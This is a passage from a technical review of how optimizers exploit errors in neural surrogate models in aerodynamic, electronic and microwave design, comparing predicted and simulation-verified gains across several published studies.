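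A surrogate can still extrapolate when its training designs cover the full range of every variable. Splitting the range of each of 20 variables in half gives about a million regions, each containing one corner of the design space. A training set of 10,000 designs leaves at least 99% of those regions empty, so the surrogate is extrapolating near most corners.

A design at a limit is therefore a warning sign, but it can be correct. In *Amortized Neural Optimization for Pre-Layout Signal Integrity Design Space Exploration*, Withöft, John and colleagues (2026) optimized the settings that clean up a signal after it has travelled along a circuit board. As the connection got longer, the optimized boost of high frequencies rose towards its limit of 15 decibels, while another setting stayed at its limit of zero throughout. Both results make physical sense, because longer connections weaken high frequencies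 more and using the second setting would have lowered the signal voltage.

### Evolutionary search without gradients

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each design. A genetic algorithm, one common kind, keeps a population of designs and repeatedly selects those with the best scores, combines parts of them (crossover), and makes small random changes (mutation). The following invented population of four cars, in which a higher score is better, shows how these steps can accumulate errors.

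| Car | Nose | Tail | True value | Surrogate's error | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain | plain | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| B | plain | plain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | hooked | plain | 9 | +3 | 12 |
| D | plain | ridged | 9 | +3 | 12 |

Selection keeps C and D, which have the highest predicted values, and discards A, which has the highest true value. Crossover then combines C's hooked nose and D's ridged tail in a new car. If each feature lowers the true value by one point and adds three points to the surrogate's overestimate, the new car has a true value of 8 and a predicted value of 14.

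Mutation produces two variants of the new car. The true value of the first is 0.5 higher, and its predicted value is 14.5. The true value of the second is 0.5 lower, but the surrogate overestimates it by a further 2 points, so its predicted value is 15.5 and it ranks first in the next selection. In one generation, the best predicted value has risen from 12 to 15.5, while the true value of the top-ranked car has fallen from 9 to 7.5. The search used no gradient and no information about where the surrogate was wrong.

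Crossover adds errors together like this only if the surrogate's error on the nose is mostly independent of its error on the tail. If the surrogate overrates the hooked nose only when the tail is plain, the combined car loses that inflated score and ranks badly. Selection then removes that car and keeps others that the surrogate still overrates.

Particle swarm optimization, which also uses no gradients, moves a set of designs through the design space. Each step pulls every design towards the best point that design has found and the best point any design has found. A single point whose performance the surrogate overestimates can therefore attract the whole swarm.

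Albreiki, Belayouni and Gupta (2023), in *On Using Deep Learning Proxies as Forward Models in Optimization Problems*, ran a swarm search and a genetic algorithm on neural networks trained to imitate functions with known minima. One was the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular dips about 1 apart. In two dimensions, both methods found the minimum every time when they searched the true function. On a network trained with 10,000 evenly spaced points, the swarm ended 0.75 from the true minimum on average and the genetic algorithm 0.16. With 2,500 points, the distances were 1.41 and 1.24. The swarm's distance of 1.41 hardly varied between runs and matches the distance from the true minimum to the next dip along the diagonal, so the network's deepest dip was probably in the wrong place.

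In ten dimensions, the searches on the network trained with 10,000 points ended 3.69 and 4.45 from the true minimum. In two dimensions, 10,000 evenly spaced points make a grid of 100 by 100, but in ten they give only about two and a half points per axis, far too few to resolve the dips. Albreiki and colleagues also tried placing all 10,000 samples around the true minimum, but the searches ended even further away, at 6.25 and 7.9. They suggest that the lack of samples elsewhere let the network form false minima far from the true one. The same sampling gave the best results of all on the Ackley function in ten dimensions, so this explanation doesn't hold in every case.

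Some of the misses had nothing to do with the surrogate. On the two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, the genetic algorithm ended 0.91 from the minimum even when it searched the true function. The study also reports distances from the minimum rather than function values, and a distant design can be nearly as good as the best one. *Fast Genetic Algorithm for feature selection* (2024) notes that a false optimum can be arbitrarily far from the real one even when the approximation error is small. This happens when many different designs perform almost equally well, so choosing the false optimum loses little performance.

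*EngiBench* (2025), a framework for research on data-driven engineering design, tested a genetic algorithm on the design of an electronic power converter. The surrogates were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. When the researchers re-evaluated the selected designs in a circuit simulator, the results were systematically offset from the predictions in all ten runs, even though they had tuned the networks extensively. A statistical test confirmed that the predicted and simulated results came from different distributions, but it doesn't measure how much performance was lost.

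### The two searches compared

Ripples mislead evolutionary search less than gradient ascent. In the example with f(x) = −x², the surrogate's error never exceeds 0.01, so it can reverse the ranking of two designs only if their true values differ by less than 0.02. A population spread between −1 and 1 would quickly concentrate near x = 0, whereas gradient ascent stopped at x = 0.44. This advantage fades once the population has converged and the mutations are smaller than the ripples.

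An evolutionary search can reach isolated false peaks that a gradient search would miss, because mutation and crossover can jump across a stretch of poor designs, while gradient ascent climbs the hill it starts on. In the earlier experiments by Jin and colleagues, for example, an evolutionary search settled in a distant false minimum. *Deep learning in nano-photonics* (2020) warns that a surrogate may contain "singular points of totally false solutions" and that a search may converge to one in the worst case. Restarting a gradient search from many places gives it some of the same reach, so it can also converge to these false solutions.

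Finding a false peak without gradients takes many queries, especially when there are many variables. In the example with 2,048 variables, one gradient step gained about 0.2 from the error. The best of 1,000 random steps of the same size would gain about 0.015 on average, so an evolutionary search needs many generations to match the gain from one gradient step.

Withöft and colleagues ran gradient-based and evolutionary searches on the same surrogates for two kinds of circuit-board connection. The searches adjusted nine settings on a serial link and eight on a memory connection with two receivers to increase the eye height, a voltage margin that separates ones from zeros at the receiver. The table shows the average predicted gain in millivolts over 100 random connections of each kind.

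| Search | Budget | Serial link | Memory, receiver 1 | Memory, receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | up to 200 steps | 48.9 | 47.2 | 73.2 |
| Random search | up to 5,000 evaluations | 83.8 | 27.9 | 56.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 5,000 evaluations | 146.2 | 51.4 | 84.5 |
| Particle swarm | 5,000 evaluations | 147.3 | 50.9 | 84.3 |
| Differential evolution | 5,000 evaluations | 148.0 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

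On the serial link, gradient descent did worse than trying settings at random, which Withöft and colleagues attribute to local optima. The evolutionary and swarm searches found about three times the gain, but used at least 25 times as many surrogate evaluations as gradient descent took steps. All these gains are the surrogate's predictions, so they measure how well each method finds high predictions. Finding out how much of the extra gain is real would require simulating the designs each method selected.

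Some methods combine the two searches. *SurGE* (2026), a study of legged robots with springs in their joints, builds on CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws each generation from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best designs. SurGE also pushes the centre of the distribution along the surrogate's gradient. This sped up the search, but following the surrogate's gradient alone gave the worst result of the methods compared and ended in a different local minimum. The push had to shrink over time because a constant one interfered with later generations. The decomposition at the start of this section may explain why. Far from an optimum, the true slope is usually large enough to outweigh the slope error. Near a smooth optimum, the true slope approaches zero but the slope error may not, so the surrogate's gradient is least reliable in the final steps.

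## How large is the effect in aerodynamic shape optimization?

Aerodynamics offers some of the most direct measurements of the prediction gap, because an engineer can run CFD on the shape that a surrogate-based search selected and compare the resulting drag with the surrogate's prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and also solves the same problems with CFD alone, which shows how much performance is lost by using the surrogate. Depending on the starting shape, CFD confirmed between 56% and 81% of the drag reduction that the plain surrogate predicted.

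### An airfoil experiment with CFD checks

When an airliner flies close to the speed of sound, shock waves form above its wings, and beyond a certain speed the drag rises steeply. Yang and colleagues searched for airfoils (wing cross-sections) that delay this rise. They tried to minimize the average drag coefficient at six speeds, from Mach 0.71 to Mach 0.76 (71% to 76% of the speed of sound), at constant lift. Twenty design variables describe the airfoil's shape, and constraints limit its area, its thickness near the front and its tendency to pitch nose-down. Engineers measure small changes in drag in counts of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient.

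The surrogate was trained on 17,386 CFD solutions for 1,420 airfoils. Every candidate also received one real CFD run at its cruising speed, and the network used the shape and the surface pressure and friction from that run to predict drag at other speeds. Most surrogates have less information about each candidate, so this experiment is a fairly mild test.

The optimizer was differential evolution, which mutates a design by adding the difference between two others. It began with 64 airfoils and produced 32 more in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 1,664. The searches started from RAE2822, a standard test airfoil, and from two thinner versions with thicknesses of 8.1% and 10.1% of their length. The thinnest lay outside the range of the training shapes. Yang and colleagues ran each surrogate-based search five times from different random starts, and they report one result for each search that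 used CFD alone. The table gives the drag reductions in counts, with ± values that the paper describes as standard errors.

| Starting airfoil | Search | Predicted | Verified | Best verified in final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% thick | Plain surrogate | 22.6 ± 11.4 | 12.7 ± 8.0 | 15.3 ± 8.1 |
| | Uncertainty-aware | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 26.9 ± 7.4 | 28.9 ± 7.0 |
| | CFD alone | – | – | 33.5 |
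| 10.1% thick | Plain surrogate | 19.8 ± 5.3 | 16.0 ± 2.4 | 17.9 ± 3.0 |
| | Uncertainty-aware | 20.9 ± 5.5 | 22.7 ± 4.6 | 22.8 ± 4.7 |
| | CFD alone | – | – | 23.4 |
| RAE2822 | Plain surrogate | 92.9 ± 11.0 | 65.4 ± 23.3 | 69.9 ± 20.9 |
| | Uncertainty-aware | 91.6 ± 3.9 | 87.5 ± 6.0 | 87.7 ± 5.7 |
| | CFD alone | – | – | 91.5 |

The plain surrogate overstated the average reduction for all three airfoils, by 9.9, 3.8 and 27.5 counts. Across the three, about 30% of the predicted reduction did not appear in the CFD check.

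The overstatement was also consistent between runs. The paper lists an average prediction error for each airfoil. For the 10.1% airfoil, this error is 4.5 counts, but the average predicted and verified reductions differ by only 3.8, which would happen if the paper averages the size of each run's error and ignores its sign. For the other two airfoils, the average error equals the difference between the averages. Any run that understated the reduction would have made these two figures differ, so all ten runs on those airfoils must have overstated it, apart from rounding.

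The prediction gap can be much smaller than the performance lost. For the thinnest airfoil, the search with CFD alone found a reduction of 33.5 counts. The plain surrogate's selected design achieved 20.8 counts less, but the prediction gap was only 9.9. For the 10.1% airfoil, the loss was 7.4 counts and the gap was 3.8. The two were similar only for RAE2822, at 26.1 and 27.5. These losses are minimum estimates of the regret, because the search with CFD alone may also have missed the true optimum.

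Yang and colleagues ran CFD on the whole final population and picked the best airfoil, but this recovered little of the loss, improving the plain surrogate's result by only 1.9 to 4.5 drag counts. They also ran CFD on the leading design from every round and found that the plain surrogate's errors grew as the search went on. Eventually, its predicted drag kept falling while the true drag rose.

Even so, the plain surrogate improved on the starting airfoil in all three cases, and a search took 7.7 hours instead of 41.6. Preparing the training data took another 830 hours, so the surrogate saves time overall only after about 25 searches.

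### Could selection alone explain the gaps?

The optimizer's curse accounts for some of each gap. Yang and colleagues do not calculate how much, but the formulas for the curse give a rough estimate. On airfoils kept out of training, the plain surrogate's average absolute error was 0.96 counts. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s, so s is about 1.2 counts.

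With 1,664 equally good designs and independent errors, the expected overestimate is 3.4s, or 4.1 counts. The upper bound s√(2 ln N) is 4.6 counts and holds even when errors are correlated and designs differ in quality. Ma and Zhao's looser bound, 2s√(ln N), gives 6.5 counts. Selection alone could therefore account for the gap of 3.8 counts, but the gaps of 9.9 and 27.5 counts exceed both bounds.

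This calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, that they are as small at the designs the search visited as on the held-out airfoils, and that the search chose the 1,664 designs without regard to the errors. The last assumption is false for an evolutionary search, which in effect chooses from many more designs than it evaluates. This hardly matters, because the bound grows very slowly with the number of designs. It is 6.3 counts for a million designs, and reaching 9.9 counts would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ designs and 27.5 counts about 10¹¹³.

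The five runs varied a lot, with standard errors of 9.3 and 14.6 counts on the two larger gaps, so the typical size of those gaps is uncertain. But for the average to be 9.9 counts, at least one run must have had a gap of 9.9 or more. That is over eight standard deviations of the held-out error, and normally distributed errors with that standard deviation would almost never produce a gap so large.

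The most likely explanation is that the surrogate was less accurate near the selected airfoils than on the held-out ones, or that it tended to underestimate their drag. For the bound to reach 27.5 counts, s would have to be about 7 counts, six times the held-out value. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors were larger for RAE2822 because its initial drag was higher, in which case the surrogate would have been less accurate there even without a search. Results from their second network, which estimates its own uncertainty, suggest that the search also contributed. Most of the starting airfoils had errors within the range this network predicted, but the predicted range was much wider for the airfoils on which the plain search ended.

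### What the uncertainty-aware search changed

The second network adds random variation to its internal description of each airfoil to make 16 slightly different drag predictions, and the spread of these predictions is its estimate of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues scaled the spread so that 90% of the true drag values in the training data fell inside the predicted range. The optimizer then minimized the upper end of this range instead of the central prediction, so a design with more uncertain drag needed a lower central prediction to be selected.

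This raised the verified reduction by 14.2 counts for the thinnest airfoil, 6.7 for the 10.1% airfoil and 22.1 for RAE2822. The gap between the predicted and verified reductions fell from 27.5 counts to 4.1 for RAE2822. For the 10.1% airfoil, the gap changed sign, and the verified reduction was 1.8 counts larger than predicted.

Yang and colleagues report that the uncertainty-aware search reduced drag 1.47 times as much as the search with the plain surrogate. This figure is the average of the ratios for the best airfoil in each final population, which were 1.89 for the thinnest airfoil and about 1.25 for each of the others. By the same measure, the uncertainty-aware search achieved 93% of the reduction found with CFD alone.

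The method worked less well where the uncertainty estimates were poor. On held-out airfoils, the predicted range contained the true value 89.5% of the time, close to the intended 90%. But the estimates were less reliable near the thinnest airfoil, and both surrogate-based searches ended with some designs whose true drag exceeded the predicted upper limit.

The two searches also used different networks, so the uncertainty penalty may not explain the whole improvement. A difference in average accuracy probably didn't contribute, because both networks had a held-out error of 0.96 counts. But networks with the same average error can have false optima in different places.

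Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern for buffet, the shaking that begins when shock waves make the airflow over a wing unsteady. Starting from six airfoils, they searched for designs that cruise efficiently and can produce more lift before buffet starts. In the final populations, the plain surrogate's average error in the lift coefficient at which buffet begins ranged from 0.017 to 0.037. The uncertainty-aware search reduced these errors by about a third on average. In one case, the plain surrogate's error of 0.037 was larger than the verified improvement of about 0.025 for a representative design.

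### Airfoils in ShapeBench

Fazliani and colleagues measured much smaller gaps for some airfoils in ShapeBench. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, was trained on tens of millions of runs of XFOIL, an airfoil program that takes about half a second per evaluation. XFOIL is far simpler than the CFD solver in Yang's experiment. They also used XFOIL to check the results, so the gaps reflect only NeuralFoil's errors in imitating XFOIL, not XFOIL's own errors.

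One task was to minimize the average drag across six levels of lift. For the best design from each of five optimizers, the drag predicted by NeuralFoil was within 2.67% of the XFOIL value, and for four of the five it was within 0.50%. The five designs ranked in the same order under NeuralFoil and XFOIL.

The gap was larger when the goal was to maximize the lift-to-drag ratio in a single flight condition. Four optimizers first searched with NeuralFoil, and a gradient-based method then refined their best designs. For the refined airfoils, NeuralFoil predicted a ratio of about 360, while XFOIL gave about 327, which is 9% lower. Refinement had made the four airfoils almost identical, so the fact that the gap was nearly the same for all four is not independent confirmation.

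NeuralFoil's average drag error is 0.37% when the air follows the surface smoothly, so the 9% gap is about 25 times as large. Part of the difference arises because the objective is a ratio that combines errors in lift and drag. Fazliani and colleagues also note that the selected airfoils lie close to the limit of where NeuralFoil is reliable.

The 9% gap looks modest next to the losses in Yang's experiment because it is a percentage of the whole lift-to-drag ratio, whereas Yang's losses are percentages of the predicted improvement. If a designer had started from an airfoil with a known ratio of 300, NeuralFoil would have predicted an improvement of 60 and XFOIL would have calculated only 27, so more than half of the predicted improvement would have been lost.

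NeuralFoil gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each prediction, and as a safeguard, both tasks already required the optimizers to keep it above 0.90. Fazliani and colleagues report that without this and the other constraints, the search reaches predicted ratios of 400 to 700 with shapes that make no aerodynamic sense. For this problem, making an airfoil thinner and more curved steadily raises the predicted ratio but lowers the confidence score, so maximizing the ratio leads the search towards unreliable predictions.

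The surrogate's errors also affected a constraint. The airfoil's pitching-moment coefficient had to be at least −0.133, but near that limit NeuralFoil's predictions were too high by 0.003 to 0.005. An airfoil could therefore meet the limit in NeuralFoil but violate it in XFOIL. Fazliani and colleagues allowed for this by tightening the limit to −0.125 in the refinement step.

### Implausible shapes without a CFD check

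The ShapeBench passenger car with the drooping rear is a more dramatic case, but it is harder to interpret because the benchmark has no CFD evaluator for cars. Four very different optimizers all converged on this body, which had a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065, compared with about 0.2 for the most streamlined production cars. Thirteen of the 20 design variables were at their limits. Fazliani and colleagues inferred from the shape and the implausibly low prediction that the optimizers had exploited the surrogate. The surrogate's average error on ordinary test cars was only 2.4%.

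Part of the low value comes from how the benchmark defines the drag coefficient. It divides the drag force by a fixed area of 2.37 square metres, even when the optimizer shrinks the whole car. The car that Fazliani and colleagues examined in detail had shrunk to the minimum scale, 80% of normal size in every direction. Its frontal area would be 64% of the original, which alone would reduce the reported coefficient by about 36%. This flaw is in the objective, so a CFD evaluation would show the same reduction. Correcting for it raises the coefficient to about 0.10, still about half that of the best production cars.

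The benchmark's diagnostic suite also flagged this car as a likely case of exploitation. The suite first runs fixed checks on the inputs, geometry and aerodynamics. A language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads the results along with images of the predicted pressure and friction and writes a verdict. All three geometry checks produced warnings. For example, 16 of the 20 variables were at or very near their limits, and the changes in surface angles added up to 47 degrees, above the warning level of 26.

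The car passed all four aerodynamic checks, partly because the plausibility test accepts any drag coefficient between 0 and 1.5. The language model still rated the risk of exploitation as high and the car's physical credibility as low, and it recommended a CFD run to confirm the drag. The fixed checks show that the car is extreme, which makes a large surrogate error more likely, but none of them measures that error.

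Fazliani and colleagues also repeated the search with narrower limits on the design variables, and even more variables ended up at their limits. They take this as a sign that the surrogate has no credible optimum inside the allowed region. But an accurate model could behave the same way, because any smooth function is nearly linear in a small enough region unless the region contains a peak or valley, and the best point of a linear function is at the edge.

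The evidence is stronger for another ShapeBench design, a blended wing body, an aircraft whose fuselage merges smoothly into its wings. The standard tasks for this aircraft use only surface friction to represent drag. When Fazliani and colleagues minimized the predicted total drag instead, the optimizers produced a very stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio (wingspan squared divided by wing area) of about 1.02. Its predicted drag coefficient was 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design.

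Basic aerodynamic theory contradicts this prediction. A wing that produces lift also produces induced drag, and in classical theory the smallest possible coefficient is

C_L² / (π · AR)

where C_L is the lift coefficient and AR is the aspect ratio. With the task's average lift coefficient of 0.206, the minimum is 0.013. The predicted total drag is less than a third of that, so the surrogate must be wrong about this design even though no CFD run is involved in the argument.

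Requiring an aspect ratio of at least 2.5 did not solve the problem. The predicted drag rose to 0.006 to 0.007, but the theoretical minimum at an aspect ratio of 2.5 is 0.0054. That leaves only about 0.001 for friction and all other drag, which Fazliani and colleagues consider unphysical. The search had moved to a different corner of the design space, where at least four variables were at their limits.

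### Designs that held up in CFD

Some surrogate-based searches find large improvements that CFD confirms. In *CANTO*, Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads a shape from the curved surface patches in a designer's CAD file. The network's predictions are differentiable with respect to the CAD parameters, so they could optimize those parameters with a gradient-based search. They tested it on variants of the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape common in aerodynamic research. The resulting designs had 4.4% to 20.4% less drag than the best ones in the dataset that met the same volume and lift constraints, and CFD confirmed the improvements.

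This shows that an optimizer can follow a surrogate's gradient without ending at a false optimum. The comparison with the best existing designs is demanding, because a surrogate-based search that only rediscovered a good training example would show no gain. But a confirmed improvement does not mean that the prediction gap was small. In Yang's experiment, the airfoil selected with the plain surrogate for RAE2822 was 65.4 counts better than the starting shape but still 27.5 counts worse than predicted.

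In *TripOptimizer*, Vatani, Elrefaie and colleagues (2025) optimized more realistic cars. Their network, trained on 8,000 car shapes, compresses a car into a short numerical code, rebuilds the shape from the code and predicts its drag. To improve a car, they adjust part of the network that produces the code until the predicted drag approaches a chosen target. They report drag reductions of up to 11.8% and validated their results with separate CFD simulations that divided the air around the car into more than 150 million cells.

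Leibovici and colleagues checked their results with the same CFD setup that had generated their training data, which tests whether the surrogate agrees with that simulation. Vatani and colleagues used an independent simulation, which could also reveal improvements that depended on details of the original CFD setup.

These successful searches had limits that the unconstrained car search in ShapeBench lacked. The volume constraint in Leibovici's study rules out reducing drag simply by shrinking the body. Vatani's method can only produce shapes that its network can rebuild, and that network was trained on plausible cars. A search that aims for a chosen drag value can also stop before it reaches the surrogate's lowest prediction. In the ShapeBench airfoil tasks, the confidence requirement kept the search away from designs where NeuralFoil was least reliable.

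Averaging over several conditions may also help. In Yang's experiment, the plain surrogate's held-out error was 1.85 counts for a single speed and 0.96 for the average over speeds, because some of the errors cancelled. The ShapeBench airfoils followed the same pattern, with small gaps on the six-condition drag task and a 9% gap on the single-condition task. Those two tasks also had different objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of averaging.

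None of these limits guarantees a small gap. The 9% gap arose even though the optimizers had to meet the confidence requirement. When Seiler and colleagues simulated their cars, drag fell by less than predicted, partly because the surrogate left out friction. The studies by Leibovici and Vatani demonstrate new methods on selected cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often CFD confirms a surrogate's optimum.

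The table below summarizes these results. Their performance measures differ, so predicted and verified values can be compared only within a row.

| Study and task | Optimizer | Predicted gain or value | Verified gain or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, three airfoils, plain surrogate | Differential evolution | 22.6, 19.8 and 92.9 counts less drag | 12.7, 16.0 and 65.4 counts less drag |
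| Yang and colleagues, three airfoils, uncertainty-aware | Differential evolution | 33.2, 20.9 and 91.6 counts less drag | 26.9, 22.7 and 87.5 counts less drag |
| Fazliani and colleagues, airfoil drag at six levels of lift | Five optimizers | – | Drag within 2.67% of prediction (XFOIL) |
| Fazliani and colleagues, airfoil lift-to-drag ratio | Four optimizers, then gradient-based refinement | Ratio of 360 | Ratio of 327 (XFOIL) |
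| Fazliani and colleagues, passenger car | Four optimizers | Drag coefficient of 0.065 | No CFD evaluator |
| Seiler and colleagues, cars | Four shape-optimization methods | 30% less drag | 17% to 21% less drag |
| Leibovici and colleagues, simplified cars | Gradient-based search | – | 4.4% to 20.4% less drag than the best comparable design in the dataset |
| Vatani and colleagues, cars | Adjustment of the shape-encoding network | – | Up to 11.8% less drag, reported as validated by CFD |

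## Does it happen in other fields of design?

Engineers have found the same kind of prediction gap in electronics and microwave design, although its size varies widely. In the power-module study mentioned earlier, the surrogate underestimated the ceramic stress by about a quarter in the designs selected for low stress. In a study of microwave filters, most searches came close to their target according to the surrogate, but at least 90% of them failed in simulation. The study of laser pulses for fusion found hardly any gap in its main test. Drug design is harder to assess because there is usually no trusted simulation of a molecule's biological effect, so some researchers have checked designs with a second learned model.

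### Power modules: large errors at the edge of the design space

The chips in a power module sit on a sandwich of copper, ceramic and copper. Copper and ceramic expand by different amounts when heated, so manufacturing leaves the module warped and the brittle ceramic under stress. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh looked for layer thicknesses and a ceramic material that would reduce warpage, ceramic stress and permanent strain in the solder.

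Yeh ran 60 simulations, each taking about 2.9 hours, then trained a separate surrogate for each quantity on 48 of them and kept 12 for testing. The surrogates were support vector regressions, an older type of model suited to small datasets, rather than neural networks. A genetic algorithm and two swarm methods then used the surrogates to search for designs, with 20,000 evaluations per run.

When objectives conflict, such a search returns a set of compromises, each of which can improve on one objective only by getting worse on another. From these sets, Yeh simulated the designs with the lowest predicted value of each quantity and "knee" designs that balance all three, for a total of 13 distinct designs. The warpage predictions were off by only 0.5% on average. But the surrogate underestimated the ceramic stress by 26% at the lowest-stress designs from the genetic algorithm and one of the swarm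 methods, and by 13% and 17% at their knee designs.

These figures imply that the surrogate predicted a stress of about 9.6 megapascals (MPa) for the genetic algorithm's lowest-stress design, while the simulation gave 12.9 MPa. The best of the original 60 designs had a stress of 10.6 MPa, so the surrogate predicted an improvement of about 9%, but the selected design was 22% worse. The search did improve warpage, with a simulated value 4.8% below the best in the database.

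This was partly predictable from the 12 test designs, on which the surrogate's R² was 0.99 for warpage but only about 0.3 for ceramic stress. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, gave a much higher R² of 0.81 for stress. The solder-strain surrogate had a fairly good test R² of about 0.83, but its predictions were still off by up to 33% at the designs selected for the lowest strain.

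Yeh's explanation is that the optimizers concentrated their designs at the limits of the design space, where data were sparse. In the compromise sets from the two better-performing optimizers, 82% and 69% of designs had at least one thickness within 1% of a limit. The data included extreme thicknesses but few combinations of them. Each copper thickness, including the minimum, appears in 20 of the 60 designs, but only one training design combined thin ceramic with thick copper on both faces. The three largest test errors for stress all occurred in designs with that combination.

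Yeh then ran two rounds of infill with the simulated designs. The table shows the ceramic-stress results for the swarm method and the genetic algorithm, in that order. A negative error means the surrogate predicted too little stress.

| | Original search | After first infill round | After second infill round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training designs | 48 | 61 | 69 |
| Error at the knee designs | −16.5%, −13.4% | −1.2%, +2.5% | Not checked |
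| Error at the lowest-stress designs | −26.3%, −26.0% | −10.3%, −10.4% | −9.8%, −9.6% |
| Simulated stress at the lowest-stress designs (MPa) | 12.99, 12.92 | 13.01, 13.02 | 12.89, 12.86 |

Infill made the predictions much more accurate but hardly improved the designs. The prediction error for the lowest-stress designs fell by more than half, while their simulated stress changed by about 1% at most. No selected design had a stress as low as the 10.6 MPa already in the database.

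One possible reason is that the surrogate overestimated the stress of the existing 10.6 MPa design. After the second infill round, the lowest-stress designs had a predicted stress of about 11.6 MPa. If the optimizers had found the surrogate's minimum, its prediction for the existing design must have been at least that high, which is too high by about 1 MPa or more. Simulating only the selected designs does not directly correct such an error.

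The simulation is also uncertain. When Yeh divided four of the modules into finer elements, the calculated stress changed by −16% to +15%. The stress measure averages only the calculation points within 0.1 mm of the ceramic's surface, and changing the mesh moves points into or out of that layer. The original 26% error is larger than these changes, but the remaining 10% is not, so Yeh calls the stress results "indicative" and concludes that the remaining error cannot be separated from the mesh error.

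### Microwave filters: one false optimum attracts the whole swarm

A single overrated design can attract a whole particle swarm. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (Xue, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the swarm's shared pull towards the best design found so far. The designs were for frequency-selective surfaces, which are patterned metal sheets that transmit some radio frequencies and block others. A sheet repeats one square tile of 18 × 18 pixels, each either metal or empty. Because the tile is symmetric, only 45 pixels can be chosen independently, which gives 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible designs.

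The researchers simulated 10,000 random tiles over about two months and used them to build a neural surrogate. Its average error on held-out tiles was between 0.02 and 0.03. They then set two targets between 20 and 30 gigahertz: a band-pass surface, which transmits a band of frequencies, and a band-stop surface, which blocks one. A search succeeded if it found a tile whose simulated transmission curve differed from the target by less than 0.1 on average.

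An ordinary swarm search on the surrogate brought the predicted mismatch below 0.05 in most of the 100 runs for each target. But when the researchers simulated the selected tiles, only 10% of the band-stop runs and none of the band-pass runs had succeeded.

The complete failure on the band-pass target is surprising, because tiles with similar responses were common in the training data. Random tiles typically missed the band-pass target by around 0.1 and the band-stop target by around 0.3. Xue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate had become biased towards band-pass responses and predicted them even for unfamiliar tiles that behaved differently. The many training examples near the band-pass target may therefore have created false optima for it.

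In the next experiment, each member of the swarm followed only the best tile it had found itself. The table compares the success rates of this and several other searches.

| Search | Band-stop | Band-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a shared best tile | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate, without a shared best tile | 28% | 99% |
| Steered by violations of a physical law | 23% | 96% |
| Steered by disagreement among ten networks | 24% | 99% |
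| Physical-law violations, with simulation feedback | 45% | 100% |
| Network disagreement, with simulation feedback | 52% | 100% |
| Simulation of every tile | 79% | 100% |

Removing the shared best tile raised the band-pass success rate from 0% to 99% with the same kind of surrogate. This supports the researchers' explanation that the swarm had gathered around false optima.

However, the change also gave the search more chances to succeed. After each 30-step run, the researchers simulated the leading tile from every step. Without a shared best tile, the leading tile could differ at every step instead of staying the same for many steps. If each of 30 different tiles independently had a 14% chance of meeting the target, 99% of runs would include at least one success. A chance of only about 1% per tile would be enough to produce the 28% rate for band-stop. The experiment does not show how much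 of the improvement came from these extra chances.

Xue and colleagues also looked for a cheap way to detect unreliable predictions. The electric field must be continuous across the metal sheet, which requires the transmission T and reflection R to satisfy

1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T)

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. The surrogate predicts all four quantities separately, so its predictions can violate these equations, and any violation reveals an error without a simulation. On held-out tiles, the size of the violation had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.75 with the actual error. Disagreement among ten separately trained networks did about equally well, but took more computation.

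Steering the swarm by either of these measures worked no better than following the predicted performance. (The paper describes a search for uncertain tiles, but its printed algorithm minimizes the uncertainty score, so it is unclear whether the swarm sought uncertain tiles or avoided them.) The band-stop success rate roughly doubled when the researchers simulated one tile at each step and used the results to guide later steps. These runs simulated no more tiles than the runs that left all simulation to the end, so extra simulation does not explain the improvement. They also used a different rule for moving the swarm, which may have contributed.

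A run with this feedback took 158 seconds using the physical-law measure, compared with 1,419 seconds when the researchers simulated every tile. The slower search still missed the band-stop target in 21% of runs, so part of the failure on this target comes from the difficulty of the search, which a perfect surrogate would not remove.

### Inductors and transformers: plausible curves for impossible devices

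Song and colleagues call the effect an "optimization illusion" and describe another way it can arise. Their swarm searches compressed codes that represent electrical responses, rather than searching layouts directly. A decoder network turns each code into a set of response curves, and a second network estimates a layout that would produce them. If the search leaves the region of codes that the decoder has learned, the decoder can still produce smooth curves, but they may not match the response of any physical layout.

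For example, the paper compares predicted and simulated curves of the quality factor, which is higher when a component loses less energy. The curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is far enough from the predicted one to miss the target. An engineer who judged the prediction by whether it looked realistic would not notice the problem.

The method includes several safeguards. Half of the training designs are chosen to fill gaps in the range of performance covered so far. The method selects layouts whose predicted responses differ most from those in the database, then simulates them. This selection may favour layouts for which the surrogate is wrong, which is useful here because the simulated responses are added to the training data. During the design search, a penalty discourages layouts that break manufacturing rules or that the second network rates as unlikely. A final simulation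 checks the result, and if the result fails, the search restarts or continues with further tuning.

Song and colleagues report good agreement between prediction and simulation for an inductor and a transformer, and they claim to have eliminated the illusion. They don't compare prediction gaps in searches with and without the safeguards, so the size of the effect and the benefit of each safeguard are unknown. The two successful examples are also hard to interpret, because the restart rule replaces designs that fail the check.

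### Laser pulses: a small gap, except perhaps at the extremes

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a small fuel pellet, and the result depends on how the laser power changes over a few nanoseconds. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* trains a neural network to generate a pulse from a description of the pellet and the desired outcomes, such as the energy yield. The dataset contains a million simulations, and the surrogate that scores the pulses during training has an average error of 1.4%.

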